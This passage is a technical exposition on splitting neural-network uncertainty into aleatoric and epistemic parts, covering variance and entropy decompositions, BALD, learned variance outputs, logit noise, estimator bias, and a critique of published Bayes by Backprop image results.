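Here $\bar p$ is the average of the $T$ vectors, $\mathrm{diag}(p_t)$ is a matrix with the entries of $p_t$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $p_tp_t^{\top}$ is the table of all products of two entries of $p_t$. On the diagonal, the aleatoric matrix averages $p_{tc}-p_{tc}^2$, which is the coin-toss variance again. Off the diagonal it averages $-p_{tc}\,p_{tk}$, which is never positive, because an image that is a 7 cannot also be a 1. The epistemic matrix has the variance of each class probability on its diagonal, and off the diagonal it has the covariance between two classes across the draws. For the crossed seven, the matrices are

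$$\begin{pmatrix}0.09&-0.09\\-0.09&0.09\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.16&-0.16\\-0.16&0.16\end{pmatrix}$$

The −0.16 means that draws which raise the probability of "7" lower the probability of "1" by the same amount. This estimator needs only the class probabilities, since they determine the variance of a label, whereas the network in Kendall and Gal's approach has extra outputs for a noise variance.

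Shridhar and colleagues use the same estimator in their Bayes by Backprop networks but replace softmax in the last layer with normalized softplus, which applies softplus to each score and divides by the sum. They argue that softmax can reach a probability of zero only with a score of minus infinity, while softplus gets there in practice with any score below about −4. This argument fails once the division is included. For scores of 4 and −4, softmax gives the weaker class a probability of 0.0003, while normalized softplus gives it 0.0045.

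The choice between softmax and normalized softplus affects the split. In the earlier example, with scores of 4, 3 and eight zeros, softmax gives probabilities of 66%, 24% and about 1% for each of the rest, while normalized softplus would give 32%, 24% and 5.5%. The aleatoric variances of the ten classes add up to 0.50 with softmax and 0.82 with softplus. Training would adjust the scores to compensate, at least in part, but the uncertainty levels from the two kinds of network are not directly comparable.

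Shridhar and colleagues recommend gathering more data when aleatoric uncertainty is high and refining the model when epistemic uncertainty is high. This advice is unusual because, on the standard definitions, more data of the same kind reduces epistemic uncertainty, not aleatoric uncertainty.

### Reducing a matrix to one number

A ten-class problem gives two ten-by-ten matrices per image, but most uses need a single score. Adding up all the entries does not work, because class probabilities always add to 1, which makes every row of both matrices sum to zero.

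The usual choice is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace of the total has a simple form:

$$1-\sum_c\bar p_c^2=\Big(1-\frac1T\sum_t\sum_c p_{tc}^2\Big)+\sum_c\mathrm{Var}(p_c)$$

For the crossed seven, this gives 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the trace of the epistemic matrix as its score. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, instead average the diagonal over the classes, which for ten digits makes every number a tenth as large. Both scores rank images in the same order, but a reader comparing values from two papers needs to know which score each one uses.

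A single number doesn't show which classes are uncertain. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping a separate uncertainty for each class and adding them up only when a decision needs the total. For example, if only one sub-type of a medical condition calls for a costly treatment, a doctor cares mostly about the uncertainty for that sub-type. The off-diagonal entries, which are the covariances between classes, add more detail. Toure and Stephens point out that a strongly negative covariance between two classes shows that probability shifts between them from draw to draw, and that confusing a harmless diagnosis with a dangerous one is worse than confusing two harmless ones, even when the trace is the same.

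### The entropy split

Entropy splits in the same manner. The entropy of the averaged prediction, $H(\bar p)$, measures total uncertainty. The average of the entropies of the single predictions measures what would remain if the weights were known, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The difference is the *mutual information* between the label and the weights:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

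Defining the epistemic part as a difference leaves open whether it measures disagreement. Writing out the entropies and collecting terms shows that it does:

$$I=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_c p_{tc}\log\frac{p_{tc}}{\bar p_c}$$

The inner sum is the KL divergence of one draw's prediction from the average prediction. Mutual information is therefore this divergence averaged over the draws, which is zero if all the draws give the same prediction and positive otherwise. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that with a finite number of predictions this quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart several distributions are.

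For the crossed seven, each draw has an entropy of 0.325 and the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is 0.368. The smear has an average entropy of 0.693 and a mutual information of zero. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Sale and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which would make the mutual information for the crossed seven 0.531 bits.

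| | Crossed seven | Smear |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) twice |
| Total variance, per class | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0 |

Both splits distinguish the images, although the images have equal total uncertainty. The crossed seven's uncertainty is 64% epistemic by variance but 53% by entropy. A 90–10 prediction has 36% of the maximum variance but 47% of the maximum entropy, so a larger share of the total comes from uncertainty within each draw when it is measured by entropy. Whether most of an image's uncertainty is epistemic can therefore depend on the formula.

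Sale and colleagues treat both splits as cases of a single one. A forecaster states a probability for a class and receives a penalty that depends on the outcome. Total uncertainty is the smallest average penalty possible when the weights are unknown, and aleatoric uncertainty is the smallest possible when they are known. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. If the penalty is the squared error, the smallest average penalty for the crossed seven is 0.25 when the weights are unknown and 0.09 when they are known. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the values are 0.693 and 0.325.

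Mutual information can never exceed the total entropy, because the average entropy of the draws is never negative. Smith and Gal point out that this matters for adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to cause a mistake. Methods for making them typically push the network towards a confident wrong answer, which lowers the total entropy, so mutual information has to fall too. A low epistemic estimate therefore shows that the draws agree, but they may agree on a wrong answer.

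### Choosing which images to label

Mutual information entered this field as a rule for spending a labeling budget. Someone with a large stock of unlabeled images can pay to have a few labeled at a time, and wants the ones that will teach the network most. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from the natural objective, which is to choose the image whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior by the largest amount. Mutual information is symmetric, so this reduction equals a difference between entropies of labels:

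$$H(w\mid D)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(w\mid D,x,y)\big]=H(y\mid x,D)-\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(y\mid x,w)\big]$$

The left side is close to impossible to compute for a neural network, because it requires the entropy of a distribution over all the weights and a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate. With 10,000 unlabeled digits, that would mean 100,000 posteriors. The right side requires one posterior and the entropies of vectors with ten entries.

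Houlsby and colleagues named the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it selects inputs for which the average prediction is uncertain but each setting of the weights gives a confident prediction. It would select the crossed seven over the smear. An older rule, which selects the input with the highest total entropy, would not distinguish between them. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a rule of that kind repeatedly selected inputs from noisy regions, where labels provide little information. Their classifier was a Gaussian process, a different kind of probabilistic model. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) applies BALD to Bayesian convolutional networks that classify galaxy shapes.

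Depeweg and colleagues measured how much the split helps in choosing new training data. They trained small Bayesian networks, with two hidden layers of 20 units, on three artificial problems and added data over 150 rounds, choosing points by mutual information in one version and by total entropy in the other. They scored the networks by the log-likelihood of test data, where higher is better. On a simulated control task with complicated noise, mutual information reached 1.18 and total entropy 0.57. On a curve whose noise varied from place to place, the scores were −1.79 and −1.92. On a third problem, where outcomes fell into two separate clusters, the scores were almost equal at −2.04 and −2.06, because epistemic and total uncertainty rose in the same region.

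These networks are tiny and have no convolutions, so we can't infer much about image classifiers from the sizes of the gains. The training method matters more here. Ordinary variational inference, the method behind Bayes by Backprop, did not give splits similar to those from a slow but accurate sampling method, so Depeweg and colleagues used a different measure of closeness to the posterior that did.

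### How variance and mutual information are related

The two epistemic measures are close relatives when the draws do not differ much. To see this, consider the contribution of one class to the entropy, $f(p)=-p\log p$. Its second derivative is $-1/p$. Expanding $f$ around the mean $\bar p_c$ and averaging over the draws makes the linear term vanish, which leaves

$$\frac1T\sum_t f(p_{tc})\approx f(\bar p_c)-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{2\,\bar p_c}$$

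Summing over the classes and subtracting from the total entropy gives

$$I\approx\frac12\sum_c\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{\bar p_c}$$

For the crossed seven, the approximation gives ½(0.16/0.5 + 0.16/0.5) = 0.32, while the exact value is 0.368. The draws there are far apart, and the approximation improves quickly as they get closer. For draws of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), it gives 0.0200, and the exact value is 0.0201.

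Smith and Gal found a looser version of this link in 2018. They expanded the logarithm instead of the entropy, in effect replacing $\log p$ with $p-1$, and obtained the sum of the variances without the division by $\bar p_c$. They offered this as an explanation of why the variance of softmax outputs, which they call ad hoc, works fairly well for detecting adversarial examples. With two classes, the formulas agree when both average probabilities are 0.5 but differ when one class is unlikely. For example, draws of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.85, 0.15) have a mutual information of 0.0145, which the weighted formula approximates as 0.0139 and the unweighted sum as 0.005.

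Dividing by $\bar p_c$ matters because a class probability with an average near zero can have only a small variance. Toure and Stephens prove that the variance is at most $\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$, so a class with an average probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance above 0.0099. In their work on retinal photographs, the most severe grade had an average probability of about 0.06, so the division multiplies its variance by about 17.

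Toure and Stephens had the network refer its most uncertain photographs to a human and measured how often it passed serious cases among the rest as safe, over all possible referral rates. Ranking photographs by the weighted variance of the serious grades gave a score of 0.285, where lower is safer. Mutual information gave 0.436, and the unweighted variances of the same grades gave 0.606 or 0.650, depending on how they were combined. The weighted variance's advantage over mutual information nearly disappeared when Toure and Stephens replaced the variational posterior with Monte Carlo dropout (0.419 against 0.425).

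The weighted sum approximated mutual information well on the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.988 with the exact value across 7,948 test images. The approximation is poor when a few draws differ sharply from the others. If nine draws out of ten assign probability 1 to "7" and the tenth assigns probability 1 to "1", the formula gives 0.5, while the exact mutual information is 0.325. Toure and Stephens compute a measure of this lopsidedness for each class and treat the approximation as unreliable when the measure exceeds 0.3, a cutoff they describe as practical, not universal. With many classes, most probabilities are small and the errors grow. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the weighted sum overshot mutual information by 17% with their variational posterior and by 89% with Monte Carlo dropout.

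*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives the same weighted sum as the leading term of mutual information when there are many training examples. The variances in the sum shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

### How many draws are enough

The estimator of Won and colleagues divides by $T$, which makes the epistemic variance too small on average. The reason is that $\bar p$ comes from the same draws whose spread it helps to measure, so the draws lie closer to it than to the true mean $m$ of the distribution they come from. For one class,

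$$\frac1T\sum_t(p_t-\bar p)^2=\frac1T\sum_t(p_t-m)^2-(\bar p-m)^2$$

If the true variance is $\sigma^2$, the expected value of the first sum on the right is $\sigma^2$. The average of $T$ independent draws has a variance of $\sigma^2/T$, and that is the expected value of the square subtracted from it. The estimate therefore averages

$$\frac{T-1}{T}\,\sigma^2$$

which is 10% too low with ten draws, 4% too low with 25 and 1% too low with 100.

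The crossed seven is the most extreme example of this. If half of all plausible weights give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), the true epistemic variance is 0.16. Two random draws of the weights give the same prediction half of the time, and the estimated variance is then zero. When the predictions differ, the estimate is 0.16. The estimate therefore averages 0.08, half of the true value.

Toure and Stephens remove the bias by dividing by $T-1$. The corrected estimate is right only on average. In the two-draw case it is either zero or 0.32, and 0.32 is more than the greatest total variance that a yes-or-no label can have. The aleatoric estimate needs no correction because it averages one independent quantity per draw. The estimated total, $\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$, is therefore also too low by $\sigma^2/T$.

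With few draws, random error is a larger problem than bias. If the draws of $p_c$ follow a bell curve, the estimated variance for a single image has a relative standard error of about 47% with ten draws and 14% with 100. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), which studies networks that switch their activation functions at random, analyzes the same estimator and also finds that the random error is larger than the bias. The squared bias falls as $1/T^2$, while the random error, measured as a variance, falls only as $1/T$. Averaging over a test set does not reduce the bias, but it does reduce the random error, though by less if every image shares the same weight draws.

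The bias does not affect variance ratios between training sets of different sizes as long as $T$ stays fixed, because the factor $(T-1)/T$ cancels. It does not cancel between a paper that uses 10 draws and one that uses 100, so the bias would make their variance estimates differ by about 10% even if the posteriors were identical.

The estimate of mutual information has almost the same bias. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) traces it to the entropy of the averaged prediction. Entropy is concave, so random error in $\bar p$ lowers it on average, while the average entropy of the draws has no bias. The expansion above gives a shortfall of roughly $I/T$, so the estimate is again about $(T-1)/T$ of the true value on average. For the crossed seven with ten random draws, the expected estimate is 0.335 against a true value of 0.368, which is 9% low.

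Here a change of divisor is not available, because the formula has no sum of squares to divide. *Structural Limits* uses the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each draw left out in turn and extrapolates from the change:

$$\hat I_{\text{jack}}=T\,\hat I-\frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat I_{(-t)}$$

Here $\hat I_{(-t)}$ is the estimate without draw $t$. After this correction, average epistemic uncertainty stayed mostly flat as the number of draws changed. The correction is approximate and can fail with very few draws or when the predictions are close to certain. Correcting the total and the epistemic part separately can still leave their ratio biased, so the epistemic share is harder to estimate than either quantity.

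The mutual information of $T$ predictions also cannot exceed $\log T$, which limits small ensembles. If five networks each chose a different digit with complete certainty, the mutual information would be 1.61 nats, below the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes.

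## Networks that predict their own noise

A classifier's probabilities already describe noise, since an even split between "7" and "1" implies a label variance of 0.25. A network that outputs only an estimate of a quantity gives no such information. A depth network might estimate that a pixel in a photograph of a room is 4.2 meters away, and that estimate could be off by a centimeter or a meter. Drawing the weights several times would show how much the estimate varies with them, but this measures only epistemic uncertainty. To get the aleatoric uncertainty, Kendall and Gal trained the network to output a variance as well.

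### A value and a variance for every pixel

For pixel $i$, the network returns a depth $\hat y_i$ and a number $s_i$, the logarithm of the noise variance. The training data contain measured depths $y_i$ but no measured uncertainties, so the loss has to teach both outputs from the depths alone. It assumes that the measured depth follows a bell curve centered on $\hat y_i$ with variance $\exp(s_i)$. The negative logarithm of that curve, without a constant, is

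$$\tfrac12\exp(-s_i)\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\tfrac12 s_i$$

and training minimizes its average over the pixels. Using the logarithm lets the network output any number and avoids division by zero. The cost of one pixel depends on the error and the predicted variance like this:

| Predicted variance | Cost if the error is 3 m | Cost if the error is 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 447.7 | −1.80 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.005 |
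| 9 | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.30 |

Raising the variance from 1 to 9 cuts the loss for a three-meter error from 4.50 to 1.60, because it divides the squared error by nine. The same change greatly increases the loss for an accurate pixel, because the $\tfrac12 s$ term grows and there is almost no error to reduce. A network that predicted a large variance everywhere would therefore have a higher loss on every pixel it gets right. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error.

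The network has to predict the variance from the image, without access to the error, so its best prediction for a pixel is the average squared error of pixels that look like it. If half of the pixels along the edges of chairs have errors of 3 m and the other half have errors of 0.1 m, the best variance for these pixels is about 4.5 m².

The predicted variance also changes how the network learns depth. The gradient for $\hat y_i$ is the error divided by the variance, so the same error produces a gradient a ninth as large at a pixel with a variance of 9 as at one with a variance of 1. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation and argue that it makes training more robust to bad measurements. On Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes with laser-scanned depths, it reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149. The root-mean-square error barely changed (3.92 and 3.93), which is not surprising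 for a loss that gives large errors less weight.

Their experiments used a variant of this loss that replaces the bell curve with a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so the loss penalizes the absolute error instead of its square. They typically found that this worked better for regression in vision. A Laplace distribution with scale $b$ has variance $2b^2$, so using this version with the formula below requires converting $b$ to this variance first.

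### Adding the two variances

To get both kinds of uncertainty, Kendall and Gal put a distribution over the weights of the two-output network. Each weight draw then gives its own depth $\hat y_t$ and log-variance $s_t$, and the total variance for a pixel is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\exp(s_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

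where $\bar y$ is the average depth. This is the law of total variance again. If three draws give depths of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 m with variances of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.05, the epistemic part is 0.027 and the aleatoric part is 0.06. The total is 0.087, a standard deviation of 0.29 m.

The weight distribution came from Monte Carlo dropout with 50 draws. The aleatoric variance was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. The epistemic variance was high for things rare in the training set, such as people, and it fell when the training set grew. The extra output added almost no time to the 150 milliseconds the network needed per image, while the 50 draws often made prediction about 50 times slower.

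### Noise on a classifier's scores

Kendall and Gal wanted the same attenuation for classifiers, although they acknowledged that every classification task already has noise that depends on the input. Their classifier outputs a score $f_c$ and a noise level $\sigma_c$ for each class. The program adds random noise to the scores, or *logits*, before softmax, repeats this $T$ times and averages the probabilities:

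$$x_t=f+\sigma\odot\epsilon_t,\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}(x_t)_c$$

Here $c$ is the training label and each $\epsilon_t$ is a vector of standard normal draws. These draws sample the noise, not the weights, so the image goes through the network only once for each weight draw, and sampling the noise adds little time. Kendall and Gal print the formula without the minus sign, as a log-likelihood, which training has to maximize.

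Suppose a training image has a score of 4 for "1" and 0 for "7", but its label is "7". Without noise, softmax gives "7" a probability of 1.8%, and the loss is 4.0. With a noise level of 4 on both scores, the average probability of "7" is about 25% and the loss is about 1.4. If the label is "1", the same noise raises the loss from 0.02 to about 0.29. Very large noise on both scores would push every prediction towards an even split, which has a loss of 0.69 per image, so it would lower the loss only on images that the network would otherwise get wrong.

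The program has to average over the draws before taking the logarithm. If it computed a separate loss for each draw and then averaged the losses, training would drive $\sigma$ to zero, because the loss is a convex function of the scores and noise with a mean of zero cannot lower its average.

*Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021) explains the method as a model of how labels arise. Each class's score receives random noise, and the class with the highest total becomes the label. If the noise is drawn independently for every class from a standard Gumbel distribution, the label probabilities are exactly the softmax probabilities. An ordinary classifier therefore already assumes noise on its scores, of the same size for every class and image. Kendall and Gal's classifier lets the size vary by class and image. This is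 useful for a picture of a dog, where annotators might confuse several breeds but would not choose "elephant".

### Objections to the classifier

Kwon, Won and colleagues, who devised the covariance estimator based on class probabilities, criticized this approach on three grounds, which Shridhar and colleagues restate. The uncertainty estimate they attribute to it has the same two-part form as the regression formula but uses scores:

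$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_t^2)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t-\bar f)(f_t-\bar f)^{\top}$$

In this formula $t$ counts weight draws, and $\bar f$ is the average score vector.

One objection to the formula is that it measures the spread of scores, not of probabilities. Suppose the score for "1" is always 0. If two weight draws give "7" scores of 10 and 14, the variance of the score is 4, but both draws give "7" a probability above 99.99%. If the scores for another image are −1 and 1, the variance is only 1, but the probability moves from 27% to 73%. The formula assigns more uncertainty to the first image, although its probabilities barely change. It can also report uncertainty when the probabilities are identical, since scores of (0, 0) and (5, 5) both mean an even split.

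Kwon and colleagues also object that a class label has no separate noise variance to learn, because its probability $p$ already fixes the variance at $p(1-p)$. A network could output equal scores for "1" and "7" with a noise level of zero, and the formula would give zero aleatoric uncertainty even though the network rates the two labels equally likely.

They also object that the aleatoric matrix is diagonal, so it leaves out the correlations between classes. When the probability is split evenly between two digits, the covariance of their labels is −0.25, but the formula gives zero.

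These objections to the formula are correct, but Kendall and Gal did not rely on it throughout. In their segmentation results, where the network assigns a class to every pixel, they measure aleatoric uncertainty as an entropy, which is computed from probabilities. They measure epistemic uncertainty as a variance of logits, so the objection about scores applies directly to that measure.

Collier and colleagues addressed the complaint about correlations by drawing the noise for all classes jointly, with a covariance matrix that the network computes for each image. A full matrix is too large when there are thousands of classes, so they built the covariance matrix from a matrix with only a few columns and a diagonal matrix. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the network learned a strong correlation between the noise for the Appenzeller and the EntleBucher,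 two similar-looking dog breeds. A ResNet-152, a large convolutional network, was 76.7% accurate without the noise, 78.7% with independent noise for each class and 79.3% with correlated noise. Independent noise, the diagonal version that Kwon and colleagues criticized, therefore accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain.

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) goes further and models only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The covariances between classes have no effect in its approximate formula for the averaged prediction, so omitting them doesn't change the result. This depends on the formula, though. Collier and colleagues, who sampled the noise, got a small gain from the covariances.

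Logit noise is therefore useful for training a classifier, even though its noise levels are a poor measure of uncertainty. After training, one can still average the noisy softmax outputs for each weight draw and apply the variance or entropy split to the resulting probabilities.

These objections do not apply to the two-output network for regression. A predicted depth of 4.2 m does not determine its own variance as a class probability does, so the estimator of Kwon and colleagues, which requires class probabilities, cannot be used. The noise variance has to be supplied separately, either as one constant for the whole data set or as an estimate for each pixel. In *A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks*, Schodt, Merritt and colleagues (2024) avoid the second output by building both aleatoric and epistemic variance into the variances of the weights, which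 saves parameters in small networks.

### How learned variances perform

Kendall and Gal tested whether each kind of uncertainty identifies mistakes by discarding the most uncertain pixels and measuring the precision of the rest. Precision rose as they discarded more pixels. The curves were very similar for a network that modeled only aleatoric uncertainty and one that modeled only epistemic uncertainty, so the two kinds ranked the pixels similarly. Kendall and Gal suggested that when a network models only one kind, that kind tends to compensate for the missing one.

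The learned variance is likely to include error from too little training data as well as noise, because the loss is lowest when the variance matches the expected squared error, whatever the source of that error. A variance output on its own is therefore better described as a prediction of total error than as a measure of noise. Modeling both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee a clean separation either. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that separated the two in practice.

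The variance output can predict error well. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, added it to DepthAnythingV2, a large depth model built on a transformer instead of a convolutional network. They counted a pixel as wrong if its predicted and true depths differed by a factor of 1.25 or more, and as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for the image. On indoor scenes, the smallest model with a variance output marked 85% of the wrong pixels as uncertain, compared with 69% for Monte Carlo dropout with ten draws. It took 12.9 milliseconds per image, the same as the unmodified model, while dropout took 128.4.

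The variance output gave the best uncertainty estimates overall on three of the four data sets. But on aerial photographs, the smallest model marked only 24% of the wrong pixels as uncertain. Half of all pixels always count as uncertain, so random marking would have caught about 50% of the wrong ones. Landgraf and colleagues suspect the cause is the large depths in these images, which inflate the loss. They did not adjust the training settings to compensate.

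A more general problem appears when a network is large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly. Suppose the error on a training pixel shrinks to 0.001 m. The variance that minimises the loss is then 0.000001, which gives a loss of −6.4. If a similar pixel in a new image has an error of 0.1 m and the network predicts the same variance, the loss is nearly 5,000. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, explain that the loss has no lower limit once a network can fit even one training point exactly, because the variance there can keep shrinking towards zero. The $\tfrac12 s$ term stops the variance from growing without limit, but where the error is zero, it also lowers the loss as the variance shrinks.

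The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. Wong-Toi and colleagues proved that penalizing only the predicted value or only the predicted variance leaves the loss with no lower limit, so both need a penalty. As they varied the penalty strengths, the solution switched abruptly between fitting every point with no noise and predicting a flat line and treating all variation around it as noise. Useful solutions lay in a fairly narrow range of penalty strengths between these extremes.

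Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, measured how much this harms a convolutional network that estimates people's ages from photographs. They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, the full version of the loss above, where lower is better. The two-output network scored 27.4 on test images. Multiplying all its variances by a single constant, fitted on images held out from training, improved the score to 3.37. The variances had been far too small, but across the data sets they were often still ranked correctly. A network with one constant variance for every face scored 3.43, so having a variance for each image helped only modestly.

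The best score, 3.25, came from a network trained only to predict age. Jordahn and colleagues froze it and then fitted small variance predictors to its intermediate layers, using only the held-out images. Layers near the output worked less well, probably because they mostly keep the information needed to predict the age itself.

*The segmentation ceiling* (2026) uses a two-output network to estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart pumps per beat, and limits the log-variance to a fixed range. It also multiplies each example's loss by the predicted variance to the power $\beta$, treating that factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original loss, while $\beta=1$ trains the predicted value as plain squared error would, so a large variance no longer slows its training.

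A distribution over the weights should also limit the collapse. If the predicted variance is roughly the same for every weight draw, then averaging the loss over the draws gives a best variance for a training pixel of

$$(y-\bar y)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2$$

With draws of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 m and a measured depth of 4.2 m, the average prediction is correct, but the best variance is 0.027 m² instead of zero. The learned variance then includes some of the spread that the formula for total variance counts as epistemic. This spread keeps the learned variance above zero, but a mean-field posterior that is too narrow sets the lower limit too low.

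## What the Bayes by Backprop image experiments measured

Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki developed the two-convolution layer for Bayes by Backprop and published uncertainty estimates for networks they trained with it. In the conclusion of their guide, they write that they show how "epistemic uncertainties can be reduced upon more training data", but the guide has no experiment that varies the number of training images. In the abstract, they make a different claim, that uncertainty falls as training accuracy rises.

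### Two data sets of similar size

The main evidence is four numbers for LeNet-5, reported in the guide and in the paper *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Variational Inference* (Shridhar, Laumann and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained the network once on MNIST and once on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as ships and cats, then applied the covariance formula of Kwon and colleagues.

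| | Training images | Accuracy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 98% | 0.0096 | 0.0026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 69% | 0.1920 | 0.0404 |

The epistemic estimate for CIFAR-10 is about 15 times the one for MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 training set is only a sixth smaller. If epistemic variance is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, as theory predicts for large training sets, the difference in size explains only a factor of 1.2. Most of the gap must come from other differences between the data sets, above all that CIFAR-10's photographs are harder to classify than MNIST's handwritten digits.

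Shridhar and colleagues write that they expected the gap because epistemic uncertainty decreases in proportion to validation accuracy. The two results are consistent with epistemic uncertainty being proportional to the error rate, since the error rates are 31% and 2%, a ratio of 15.5, and the epistemic estimates have the same ratio. But the accuracies are reported as whole percentages, so the true ratio of error rates could be anywhere from about 12 to 21, and two points cannot establish a rule.

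They attribute the higher aleatoric estimate on CIFAR-10 to its lower accuracy, and possibly to its smaller number of training examples, although a shortage of examples should raise the epistemic estimate instead. Calling the 0.1920 irreducible is also doubtful, because a larger network in their later experiments classified 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At least some of LeNet-5's aleatoric estimate therefore came from structure the network had failed to learn, rather than from noise.

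### Weights that narrow during training

The guide also plots the standard deviation of one randomly chosen LeNet-5 weight after 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100 epochs (passes through the training set) on MNIST. The standard deviation falls throughout, and Shridhar and colleagues take this to mean that the distributions become more confident as the network processes more data.

However, the second epoch repeats the same 60,000 images as the first, which adds no information, because the posterior depends on which images are in the training set. In the formula $\sigma^2=1/(1+c)$ above, the curvature $c$ is a sum over the training images, so ten times as many images would make it roughly ten times as large. More epochs only give the optimizer more time to reach the width the formula gives.

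Whether the weight variances rise or fall during training depends on their initial values. Shridhar and colleagues observed variances that began large and gradually decreased. They also found that a very small initial standard deviation worked about as well and trained faster. With that small initial value, the variance of a weight that has little effect on the loss should grow over the epochs, because the KL term pulls the weight's distribution towards the prior.

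The paper reports that the standard deviation was still falling fairly steeply after validation accuracy on MNIST had reached 99%. The weight distributions were apparently still changing when the accuracy stopped improving. An uncertainty estimate from such a network therefore depends partly on when training ends, so an experiment on training-set size would need to train every network until both its accuracy and its variances settle.

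### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

The Bayesian networks matched ordinary ones on the easier data sets and were slightly behind on CIFAR-100:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, Bayes by Backprop | 98% | 69% | 31% |
| LeNet-5, ordinary | 98% | 68% | 33% |
| AlexNet, Bayes by Backprop | 99% | 73% | 36% |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 99% | 73% | 38% |

Shridhar and colleagues report one result per network and do not show how much it varies over repeated training runs, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance. They also list 99.5% on MNIST and 83% on CIFAR-10 for Gal and Ghahramani's LeNet-5 with Monte Carlo dropout, but say that they could not reproduce those results.

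The distribution over weights reduced overfitting. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary AlexNet without dropout reached 83% accuracy on the training images and 38% on the validation images. With 25 weight draws, the Bayesian version reached 54% and 37%. The gap shrank only because training accuracy fell. An ordinary AlexNet with three dropout layers had almost no gap, at 39% and 38%.

Halving the number of filters raised the Bayesian AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 79%. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that the smaller network generalizes better. The KL penalty, which is summed over all the weights, may instead have been too strong for the larger network to fit the data well. If so, the larger network's weight distributions, and the epistemic estimates that depend on them, would partly reflect the number of filters.

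### Softplus normalization and the revised table

In 2019 Shridhar and colleagues revised their paper and retitled it after softplus normalization, their replacement for softmax, which applies softplus to each score and divides by the sum. Their argument for it does not hold, as explained above, but softplus does grow linearly, much more slowly than the exponential in softmax. If the other nine scores are zero, a class needs a score of 6.8 to reach a probability of 99% with softmax, but about 618 with normalized softplus. If the network lowers the other scores to −4, a score of about 16 is enough with normalized softplus.

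For the same scores, normalized softplus usually spreads the probability more evenly, which should raise the aleatoric estimate. In the revised results it is far lower. These are the figures for CIFAR-10, with VGG, a deeper convolutional network, added to the comparison:

| Network | Accuracy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 69% | 0.00099 | 0.0404 |
| AlexNet | 73% | 0.00099 | 0.0002 |
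| VGG | 85% | 0.00099 | 0.0013 |

On MNIST the aleatoric value is 0.00110 for all three networks. The LeNet-5 estimate for CIFAR-10 is about 190 times smaller than it was with softmax, and MNIST now appears to be the noisier data set. It is also hard to see how networks with such different accuracies could have the same prediction noise to five decimal places.

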